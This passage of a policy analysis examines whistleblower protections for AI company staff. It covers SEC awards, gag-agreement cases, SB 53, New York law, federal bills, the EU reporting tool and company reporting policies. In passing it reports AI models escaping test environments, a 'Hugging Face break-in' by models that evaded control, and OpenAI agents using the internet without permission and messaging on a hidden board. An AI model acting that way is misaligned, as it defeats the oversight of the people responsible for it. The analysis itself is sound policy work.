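The SEC's whistleblower awards fell by 90 percent in two years and then partly recovered. The award totals in the table come from *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026) and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The enforcement case counts come from *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) for 2023 to 2025 and from the SEC (2026) for 2026. These counts leave out follow-on proceedings, which mostly bar people from the industry after another case.

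| Fiscal year | Total awards | People paid | Average award | New enforcement cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million | 501 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million | 431 |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million | 313 |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million | 235 |

A few huge awards distort the totals. One award of $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 figure. In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to a whistleblower who helped show that a company misled investors about one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). Without that award, the 2026 average would be about $1.7 million.

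The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower award claims it decided between October and December 2025, the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Smoak thinks the SEC has become stingier, but still sees strong support for the programme within the agency.

The fall in enforcement may matter more in the long run. Awards follow cases by a year or more, so the small number of cases in 2026 will limit awards later in the decade. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in 2026. Even if whistleblowers qualified for awards in every case and the SEC collected all the money, awards at the maximum rate would total about $329 million, a little over half of what it awarded in 2023. The agency also has fewer people to investigate tips. About 18 percent of its staff left in one fiscal year, according to GAO's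 *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026).

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that the number of cases and the size of the penalties are not the best measures of its work. That may be true for investors, but whistleblowers' awards depend on both. Employees also can't easily plan around a reward that changes with each administration's enforcement policy, because they may report under one chairman and claim the award under another.

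### Rule 21F-17

The SEC also bans gag agreements. Rule 21F-17, which took effect in 2011, says that nobody may "take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication. Because the rule covers "any action", the SEC does not have to show that a company silenced someone.

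The SEC brought its first case over a gag agreement in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had made witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had stopped from coming forward, but KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty. *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower, describes the case as the precedent for later action against restrictive contracts.

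Later cases extended the ban to other terms. According to the employment law firm Outten & Golden, two investment advisers had made nearly 300 departing employees state that they had filed no complaints against the firm before they could receive severance pay. Employees who had filed one had to lie, disclose it or give up the money, even though the term didn't forbid complaints. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it themselves. GAO notes that the SEC had brought 32 cases for impeding reports by November 2024, and that this was the largest penalty among them.

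On 22 May 2026 the SEC announced a settlement under the rule with the shoe retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements had required departing staff to give up any SEC award. An employee who signs such a waiver can still talk to the SEC but no longer has a financial reason to. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) identifies the case as the first under the rule since Atkins became chairman. In March, Debevoise had thought the SEC was de-emphasizing the rule.

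The legal basis of the rule against gag agreements is open to dispute because the SEC, rather than Congress, wrote the rule. *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (National Law Review, 2024) discusses whether the agency had the power to make it. A legislature that wanted a similar ban for AI could avoid this question by writing the ban into statute.

### GAO's findings on gag agreements

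For its March 2026 report on gag agreements, GAO interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists from six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most of the specialists said that broad or unclear agreements deter employees from reporting misconduct even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. An employee who wants to find out may have to pay a lawyer before she reports anything. The interviews cannot show how many disclosures these agreements have prevented.

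The most specific evidence came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition. Some potential witnesses refused to talk to the agency, or told it less, because of their agreements. Others spoke only after notifying the company under investigation, as their contracts required. FTC officials said this gives the company time to prepare its answers and shape testimony.

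The FTC has declared such terms unenforceable but, unlike the SEC, did not report taking action against them. It also cannot pay whistleblowers or protect them from retaliation. OSHA will not approve a worker's settlement with an employer if the terms stop the worker from reporting to the government in future. Employees therefore have very different protection depending on which agency they call, and most will not know this when they sign a contract.

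### The complaint about OpenAI's contracts

The insiders who complained about OpenAI's contracts in July 2024 had written to the SEC, the *Washington Post* reported. Their letter to the SEC's chairman at the time, Gary Gensler, made four main allegations:

- Non-disparagement terms had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
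- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Staff had to give up any whistleblower award.

If the allegations were accurate, the second and fourth terms closely resembled those in the KBR and Foot Locker cases. Being a private company would not have protected OpenAI, because in 2023 the SEC had fined another private company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 for making departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The whistleblowers also would not have needed to find anyone whom the contracts had silenced.

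They asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements, fine the company for each improper one and make it tell current and former staff about their rights. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the contracts has become public. The Foot Locker case was the first such case under Atkins, so the SEC had announced none against OpenAI in his first year as chairman. It may have investigated and found no violation, or decided that the company had already fixed the problem. OpenAI changed its exit terms after an outcry from staff and the press, before the complaint was public, so the SEC deserves little credit for the change. Without a penalty, the whistleblowers would also receive no award, because awards are a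 share of the penalty, up to 30 percent.

### The trade-secret exception

An AI engineer who reports a danger may have to reveal how a model works, and her employer could accuse her of disclosing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a lawsuit if she files it under seal.

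Employers must mention this immunity in any contract that covers confidential information, or in a policy that the contract refers to. An employer that fails to do so can still sue an employee over trade secrets, but cannot recover extra damages or legal fees.

The exception has gaps that matter for AI. A tester who sends a regulator the logs of a model's escape is covered if she suspects that the company broke a law, but may not be if she only thinks the model is dangerous. The exception does not cover disclosures to journalists or to safety institutes outside government. The act also does not excuse unlawful access, so she could still face legal action if she broke into a colleague's account to get the logs. She is safest if she reports what she has already seen in her own work and tells the official where to find the rest.

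### Would a share of the penalty work for AI?

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the resulting sanction, perhaps the 10 to 30 percent that the SEC pays. Their argument is reasonable when an AI company or its customers break a rule that carries a large fine. One of their examples is AI chip smuggling, which resembles financial crime because people do it for money and try to hide it.

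Existing programmes may already cover some dangerous conduct at AI companies. For example, an employee could report possible securities fraud if a company told investors it had tested a model for months when it had tested it for only days. Debevoise notes that misleading claims about AI are a priority for the SEC, although by March 2026 the agency had charged only one AI-related fraud under Chairman Atkins.

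The False Claims Act could also apply if the company sold the model to the government. In July 2025 the biotechnology company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies gene-sequencing systems with weak cybersecurity. The government argued that the claims for payment were false whether or not a hacker had broken in. Illumina did not admit liability, and the former employee who had filed the suit received $1.9 million. This is a useful precedent because she was paid for exposing a danger before anyone had shown that it had caused harm. But the case depended on a sale to the government and on what the company had promised about the product.

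The model that escapes from its test computer a week before launch is a harder case for paid tips. If no law requires the company to contain the model, there is no sanction from which to pay the tester who reports the escape. She also has no fraud to report if the company has made no false statement about safety.

Even where a rule exists, the fine may be too small to fund a useful award. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so a single maximum penalty would not qualify. Without that threshold, the SEC's rates of 10 to 30 percent would give the whistleblower $100,000 to $300,000. The engineer in the earlier model, who had $2 million in shares, faced an expected cost of $1.5 million. A guaranteed $300,000 would reduce the value she must place on preventing the harm from $5 million to $4 million.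 That might persuade a few more people to report, but most people who would stay silent at $5 million would also stay silent at $4 million.

Financial cases produce large sums partly because wrongdoers can be forced to return the money they made. About 69 percent of the $1.095 billion that the SEC obtained in 2026 was such profits and interest on them, and $343 million was penalties. A near miss at an AI company may have produced no profit to return.

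An award is also far from certain. The SEC paid 48 people in 2025 and received about 15,000 tips that year, excluding those from its two most prolific tipsters. That suggests odds of roughly one in 300, which would give a $4 million award an expected value of about $13,000. Most of the awards were for tips from earlier years, and an engineer with documents has much better odds than the average tipster. Still, she would need a 38 percent chance of that award to cover her expected cost of $1.5 million.

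Timing is the more basic problem for early warning. The SEC pays only after it has investigated, won and collected, which can take years, so the award can't support an insider who loses her salary in the meantime. Basing the award on a share of the sanction can also reward waiting. Suppose a company files a false safety report every month, each carrying a $1 million fine. An employee who reports the first could earn at most $300,000, while one who waits for ten could earn $3 million. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, but it may be hard to prove when someone first understood what she was seeing.

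A fixed payment would work better for warnings about dangers. An authority could pay, say, $500,000 for any warning that leads it to order a change, whether or not the company broke a rule. Ten payments a year would cost $5 million. The authority would need experts to tell serious warnings from exaggerated ones. It would also have to pay for warnings about harm that never happened, since the purpose is to prevent harm.

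Safety testers would need a special rule, because an award for reporting dangers to the government might tempt them to withhold findings from their employer. The SEC faced the same problem with auditors and compliance staff. It generally makes them wait 120 days after reporting internally before they can claim an award, unless they reasonably believe that going to the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors. Most AI systems would launch before a tester's 120-day wait ended, so the exception would also have to cover physical harm to the public.

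## What AI whistleblower laws and bills protect

Reward programmes pay whistleblowers a share of fines, so they would not help a tester whose model escapes a week before launch if there is no fraud to report and no fine. She could also lose her job for reporting the escape, because most American laws that protect private-sector whistleblowers cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a company can launch a dangerous model without breaking any law.

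### Dangers that break no law

Existing federal laws would give the tester little protection. AIR21 covers only aviation. Sarbanes-Oxley could apply if she works for a listed company, but her report would have to involve fraud or a breach of securities rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of public danger, but it protects only federal employees.

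California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, matters more in practice because most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in the state. It protects employees in any industry who report a suspected violation of a law or regulation. The tester would still need to name a rule the company might be breaking.

*A Right to Warn* criticized this gap in 2024 because many of the risks its signatories feared were not yet illegal. The gap remained two years later. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee.

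Legislators can close the gap by protecting warnings of danger whether or not anyone has broken a law, as Britain does. They can also close it by giving AI companies new legal duties, so that a warning about a dangerous model counts as a report of a breach. California has done some of both, while the European Union relies mainly on new duties.

### Two tests for a danger

A law that protects warnings of danger has to define which dangers count. American law has long protected federal employees' warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court explained how to apply this standard. The chief of the US Park Police had told a newspaper that her force was short of officers, and the court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. A harm that could occur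 only under improbable conditions does not qualify.

The tester would have a good case on likelihood and timing, because her model has escaped in a few of several hundred runs and the launch is seven days away. She would also have to explain what the model could do once it escaped. A colleague who fears that AI systems will escape human control sometime in the 2030s would have a much weaker case, because he could not show that the harm was near or describe how it would happen.

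The other test sets a minimum size for the harm. In California's SB 53, the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

A minimum like this doesn't account for how likely the harm is, as long as the risk is real enough to matter. Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and another is almost certain to kill 40. The first would kill 10 people on average and the second about 40, but only the first could meet California's test.

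The numbers look more precise than the word "substantial", but a tester can rarely estimate damage that well. She may think an escaped model could cause anywhere from $10 million to $5 billion in damage. The law requires only that she have reasonable cause for her belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. Still, her legal position is strongest if she describes the worst case, which may make her sound alarmist to the people she needs to convince.

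### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a warning about a danger is a protected disclosure if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The whistleblower is an employee whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone.
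2. The employer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
3. The whistleblower has reasonable cause to believe that the employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.
4. The danger comes from a foreseeable risk of harm above the minimum size, which a model would contribute to by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by evading control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
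5. The report goes to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the whistleblower, or another safety employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

California therefore uses both tests, and some serious warnings fail one of them. An AI system that destroyed $2 billion of company data would exceed the financial minimum but might not endanger anyone's health or safety. The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack by models that had evaded control, but no estimate puts the damage close to $1 billion. To be protected, an employee who had predicted it exactly would have had to argue that something far worse was also a real possibility.

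Protection also depends on the employee's job. Ganz and Koch worry that courts may not protect testers whose job is to report dangers. SB 53 covers safety staff, which addresses that worry, but it leaves out most of their colleagues. For example, an engineer who finds AI agents' messages while repairing a server may not be responsible for safety risks, so she may have no protection if she warns about a danger that breaks no law.

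SB 53 gives broader protection to people who report a breach. It gives companies new duties, and safety staff can report a suspected breach of any of them without showing that it could hurt anyone. Other employees can do the same under the state's general whistleblower law. One especially useful duty requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and to comply with it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had used a company that ignored its own safety policy as an example of a danger that breaks no law, but a large developer that does this in California now breaks the law.

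However, the protection depends on what a company has promised in its framework. A framework that commits a company to "appropriate testing" gives an employee little to report if the company cuts a six-month test to a week. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The large developers must also run an internal channel that safety staff can use anonymously. The whistleblower only has to believe in good faith that the information indicates a danger or a breach. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response, so the channel has to carry messages both ways without revealing who she is. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report.

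This meets part of what *A Right to Warn* asked for, but the timetable is slow. A report filed seven days before a launch might not reach the board until three months after it. The duty to tell staff about their rights, through a notice at work or an annual letter, may help more people, because more than half of the respondents in Koch's survey did not know about their company's whistleblowing policy.

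California legislators weakened the bill shortly before they passed it in September 2025. A Legislature analysis shows that amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine for companies from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also replaced a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that companies use internally with one to send the state confidential summaries. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. State Assembly committee staff described the 2025 bill as "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

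*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late changes for narrowing who qualifies and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" is too strong for employees who report a breach, since every employee in the state has some protection for that, but it fairly describes the protection contractors get for warning about a danger. AI companies use contractors for a lot of their testing, and xAI's contractors reported that Grok was producing child sexual abuse material.

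There is little evidence yet of how SB 53 works in practice. The attorney general must publish anonymised figures on reports from safety staff every year, but only from January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the law, treats its first years as an experiment that other governments can learn from. It also concludes that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Insiders could supply some of it, but the Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports of critical safety incidents from anyone, is not on the law's list of protected recipients. Safety staff who report to the attorney general instead have the law's full protection.

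### New York's labour law

New York protects warnings of danger without setting a minimum size for the harm. Since 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has covered employees who reasonably believe that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law applies to every industry and job and covers former employees and individual contractors. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of illegality.

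The law requires people to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body. They can skip this step if, for instance, they reasonably fear that the public is in imminent and serious danger or that their employer will destroy evidence. The tester with seven days left would probably qualify for an exception, but she might later have to defend in court her decision not to tell her employer first.

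New York also has a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act has no whistleblower section, but the state's broad Labor Law already protects employees who report a breach of these duties. In September 2026, the state's attorney general asked insiders to submit reports.

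Most frontier AI staff do not work in New York, and employees cannot choose which state's law protects them. If two engineers at the same company sent the same warning about the same model, the one in Manhattan would be protected and the one in San Francisco would not.

### Bills before Congress

A federal law would remove that difference. The leading proposal is U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect three kinds of report:

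- a breach of federal law in developing or using AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

Leopold Aschenbrenner's concerns about OpenAI's security, which he took to its board, might have fitted the last of these.

The bill is broader than SB 53 in most ways. It covers current and former employees and contractors in any job at any business that uses AI, so it would protect a nurse who reported a dangerous diagnostic system. People could report to their managers, a regulator, the police, the attorney general or any member of Congress. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the protection for people who report dangers that break no law to be the bill's most important feature.

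The bill's wording has a serious weakness because it protects warnings about a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not warnings about the danger itself. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that no other federal whistleblower law has this condition and that the bill does not define it. A whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence.

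An example from OpenAI shows how hard this could be to apply. Two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, on-call staff investigated a security alert and advised that the test could continue. An employee who disagreed would have had to argue that an investigation by qualified colleagues was not an appropriate response.

The condition could also hurt the people who warn earliest. An engineer who tells her manager about a danger an hour after finding it is giving the company its first chance to respond. Because the company cannot yet have failed to respond, its lawyers could argue that her report was not protected. A court might reject that argument, since the bill also covers conduct that she reasonably believes to be a violation. But Congress could remove the doubt by deleting a few words, as Gitau and colleagues recommend.

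The bill has other gaps. The only breaches of law it covers are breaches of federal law, so an employee who reported that her company had ignored its SB 53 framework would have to rely on California's law or show that the breach left a danger unaddressed. The bill does not clearly protect a colleague who helps a whistleblower check her evidence. Its time limits are also confusing, because a whistleblower could sue up to six years after the retaliation but would first have to complain to the Labor Department under AIR21's procedure, which has a 90-day deadline. If she relied on the longer limit, she might lose her claim.

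The Senate referred the bill to its labour committee on the day Grassley introduced it. It had still not become law in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that senators submitted more than 200 amendments to the defence bill on 24 June, including this one. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which means that senators could call it up later but had not agreed to debate it. The defence bill was still before Congress in early December.

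U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, includes whistleblower protection in a much larger proposal. Its definition of an "AI violation" covers only breaches of federal law, with no mention of danger or weak security. But it also protects the kinds of disclosures listed in the law for federal employees, which include warnings of a substantial and specific danger. If courts apply that list to private companies, the draft would cover dangers without the condition about the company's response. They might instead decide that a list written for government staff does not fit private companies, so an engineer could not safely rely on this protection until a court had ruled.

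The draft would also create new federal duties for frontier AI companies. Licensed auditors would check the largest ones twice a year and judge whether each was following its published safety framework. Employees could then report breaches of these duties. The auditing rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, and some of the protection would end with them. Another section covers the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development. That could affect SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it.

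Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could help whistleblowers indirectly. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems and asked for a committee session on the bill in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). If federal law required companies to contain their models during tests, an engineer who saw one escape could report a violation without having to prove danger.

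None of these proposals was law in early December 2026, so the protection of most American AI staff still depended on their state.

### The European Union's reporting tool

European law protects reports of breaches, but it defines companies' duties so broadly that reports about many dangers qualify. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include serious effects on public health, safety and security, with no minimum number of deaths. If a developer knows that a model can escape its test environment and does nothing, an employee can reasonably suspect a breach of the Act, or at least that one is likely. The Whistleblower Directive covers both cases.

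In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches. Insiders can use it to report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Gitau and colleagues describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel to specialise in AI.

The tool opened more than eight months before the Whistleblower Directive was due to cover reports of AI Act breaches, which begins on 2 August 2026 under the act's timetable. Until then, the tool's users relied mainly on anonymity, because the directive protected them only if their report also concerned a subject it already covered, such as product safety or personal data.

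Each country also enforces the directive through its own law and courts. A researcher at an AI company's Paris office can challenge a dismissal in the French courts. Her colleague in San Francisco can send the AI Office the same evidence, but a French court can probably do little about a dismissal in California.

### Four disclosures under five regimes

Suppose that four people each have a reasonable belief and honest motives, and work where the law in question applies:

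- An evaluator on a company's safety staff tells the authorities that a model is likely to escape its test environment. She expects it to disrupt a hospital's computers, injure a few patients and cause $20 million in damage.
- An employee reports that the company skipped a safety test it had promised to run.
- An outside tester, whom the company invited but does not pay, reports a danger.
- An employee reports a danger to a regulator, hears nothing for a year and goes to the press.

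The table shows whether each would be protected. The last two rows cover proposals and show what would happen if Congress passed them as written.

| | Escape with limited damage | Skipped test | Unpaid outside tester | Press, after regulators do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only if it also involves a breach of SB 53 or another law | Yes, if a large developer promised the test in its framework | No | No |
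| New York | Yes | Yes, if skipping it breaks a law or creates a danger | Probably not | No |
| European Union | Probably, as a likely breach of the AI Act | Yes, if the AI Act required the test | Probably, if the danger involves a breach | Yes, if the danger involves a breach |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Only if it breaks federal law or leaves a danger unaddressed | No | No |
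| Great American AI Act draft | Possibly | Probably, if the framework required it | Probably not | No |

The employee who reports the skipped test is the easiest to protect because she only has to compare what the company promised with what it did, without predicting anything. Precise public promises therefore protect whistleblowers as well as the public, but they also expose a company to more reports and fines, so a cautious legal department may promise less.

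Unpaid testers have little protection in the United States because the laws and bills depend on employment. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. Nathan Labenz, who says OpenAI removed him from its GPT-4 testing programme after he went to the board, would have had no claim under any of the American laws or bills.

Professional evaluators have a similar problem. Gitau and colleagues describe researchers at independent organisations that test models before launch, often through an unpaid partnership with the developer. Such a researcher might discover that the developer had published only the favourable results. The bill would stop her employer from punishing her, but it would not stop the developer from refusing to give her organisation access to its next model. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone who has access to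 a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

The history of Sarbanes-Oxley supports a wider definition. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department read that law narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, eight years after passing it, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered contractors' employees. AI whistleblowers could face the same delay if Congress starts with a narrow definition.

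Developers can reasonably object that they invite outside testers voluntarily, and may invite fewer if ending a test could lead to a lawsuit. A law could reduce this risk by letting developers end a test for any reason except a protected report, and by requiring outside testing so that they could not avoid lawsuits by inviting nobody.

The employee is protected for going to the press only in Europe. The directive covers public disclosure if the authority has not taken appropriate action by its deadline, which would have passed well before the year was up. In the United States, she keeps her protection for the original report to the regulator. But if the company dismisses her the day after the article appears, it will cite the article as the reason, and she will have to prove that her earlier report contributed to the dismissal.

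Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure, except of classified information, in three situations: when earlier reports have brought no adequate action in a reasonable time, when the danger is imminent and serious, and when official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. They also suggest that this protection could be an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies could innovate freely if their staff could alert the public to a serious risk. This suggestion is less convincing, because a newspaper can embarrass a company but has no power to order it to stop, and journalists would struggle to judge whether a model's test results were alarming.

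### How broad the protection should be

Courts already exclude remote and vague fears when they assess federal employees' warnings of danger. This addresses a common worry that danger standards protect speculation, since any powerful model might do harm and an employee could describe almost every launch as dangerous. More importantly, a whistleblower law only forbids the employer to punish the person who speaks. It does not oblige anyone to believe her or to delay a launch. A mistaken warning mainly takes up the time of the people who check it, and they can give unconvincing warnings low priority.

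Trade secrets are a stronger reason for caution. A report on a model's escape may reveal how the company trains and tests its systems. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a whistleblower could send that report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices vary in how well they protect secret files. Narrowing the list of dangers would not solve this, because a report about a possible catastrophe may contain more sensitive details than one about a minor fault. It makes more sense to control who receives the report and how they store it. SB 53 does some of this by exempting whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law and requiring officials to strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security before passing a report to another part of government.

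National security raises the same problem in a more serious form, since a report might describe how a model helped a tester design a weapon. SB 53 largely defers to the federal government on this. It does not count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Its danger provision therefore does not protect an engineer in California who fears that a lawful military use of her company's model will kill civilians. The federal bill would let her go to Congress, which can examine secret programmes without publishing them. That seems better than leaving her with no protected route.

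Supporters of broad protection argue that the people closest to the technology need it most. When senators introduced the federal bill, the Office of Senator Coons (2025) quoted Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said that employees have first-hand knowledge of practices that could endanger the public. That is a good reason to protect safety staff, as SB 53 does, and to protect other employees, because they can come across problems too. For example, anyone who looked in the right place on a software server could see the message board that OpenAI's agents used.

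California's minimum size is harder to defend if the aim is early warning. Legislators chose it to concentrate on the worst risks and to spare smaller companies, and a state office with few technical staff needs a way to set priorities. But the office could deal with the most serious reports first once they arrive. A minimum size for protection affects employees while they are still deciding whether to speak, and the first signs of a serious problem are often small. In May 2026 OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission. A warning then would have given the company the most time to act, but nobody could yet have pointed to 50 likely casualties or $1 billion in damage.

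## What happens to a warning after it is received

A warning has no effect until someone acts on it, even if the law fully protects the whistleblower. Whoever receives it has to record it, judge whether it is serious and credible, gather evidence, decide what to change and tell the whistleblower the result. A company can sometimes do all of this in an afternoon, while a public office starts with only the report and may have nobody who can read the AI system's logs.

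### A safety report at OpenAI

Suppose the tester whose model escapes a week before launch works at OpenAI and wants to stay anonymous. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff should normally discuss safety worries in the course of their work. If that fails or feels unsafe, she can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service OpenAI introduced in April 2024. Compliance runs the line and can send her questions through it without learning who she is.

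The next steps depend on how Compliance classifies her report. A report that a colleague broke the law or deliberately broke a company policy counts as misconduct. In that case, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns an investigator, and normally gives her an update within 30 days. In cases such as retaliation or harassment, it may contact her again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

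A warning about an escaping model is more likely to count as an "AI safety concern", and OpenAI sets no deadlines for those. Compliance reviews the concern with experts in the subject. It can then refer the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or take no further action if it concludes that the right people are already dealing with it. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation, and promises only to tell her when the review is over.

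Treating safety concerns differently is sensible because staff at an AI company often disagree about risk, and a compliance officer cannot settle whether a safeguard is strong enough. Compliance therefore checks only whether the right people made the decision with enough information. But qualified staff can be wrong, as they were when they let OpenAI's hacking test continue two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Such a review might have approved their decision.

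OpenAI's policy on raising concerns has improved since 2024, when it was three pages long. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new 13-page version the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company and finds that it at least partly meets 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI counts the deadlines among the main improvements, though they would not help someone with a safety concern. AIWI found no right of appeal, no explanation of how independent Compliance is from the executives, and no commitment to the quarterly reports to directors that California requires. OpenAI may do some of these things without stating them in the policy.

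If the tester's report reaches the Safety and Security Committee, she has a good chance of a competent hearing. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs it, and the OpenAI Foundation has added Paul Christiano of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The committee can halt a release under terms OpenAI agreed with state attorneys general in October 2025. But the policy gives her no direct route to the committee, so she depends on Compliance to forward her report before the launch.

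### Five companies' reporting policies

Only OpenAI and Anthropic publish policies written for this purpose, and Anthropic's covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it has not made public. The scores in the table come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rated each company's policy on 29 points.

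| Company | Public policy | Who receives or oversees reports | Anonymous reports | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its scaling policy | Under its 2025 rules, the Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board if the report is about that officer | Yes | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's general code of conduct | Managers, personnel staff or Google's ethics and compliance staff | Yes | 5.6 |
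| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance | Yes | 5.4 |
| Meta | Only parts | Under a planned AI procedure, a governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | Yes | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | Compliance or legal department | Yes, with no stated technical safeguards | 1.0 |

Small differences between these scores mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes such a channel and the institute had given it full marks for the same point in late 2025. It also gives zero wherever it has no information. Meta's overall score has risen from 2.2 in the ratings the Future of Life Institute (2025) published about half a year earlier. Meta has since answered the institute's survey, so some of the rise may come from better information rather than better rules.

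OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the staff who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. These claims of independence are hard to check. When the institute looked for evidence in 2026 that reports go to someone impartial, it gave Google 8 out of 10, Anthropic 5, and the other three companies it assessed 3 each.

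Under Meta's plan, an engineer who thinks the chief AI officer is rushing a model would send the report to that same officer. A company can easily fix this weakness by sending such reports to a board member instead.

xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, offers the least detail. In its survey answers, the only concerns its policy explicitly covered were violations of laws and regulations, so a warning about a dangerous but lawful model might not qualify. It also set no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report.

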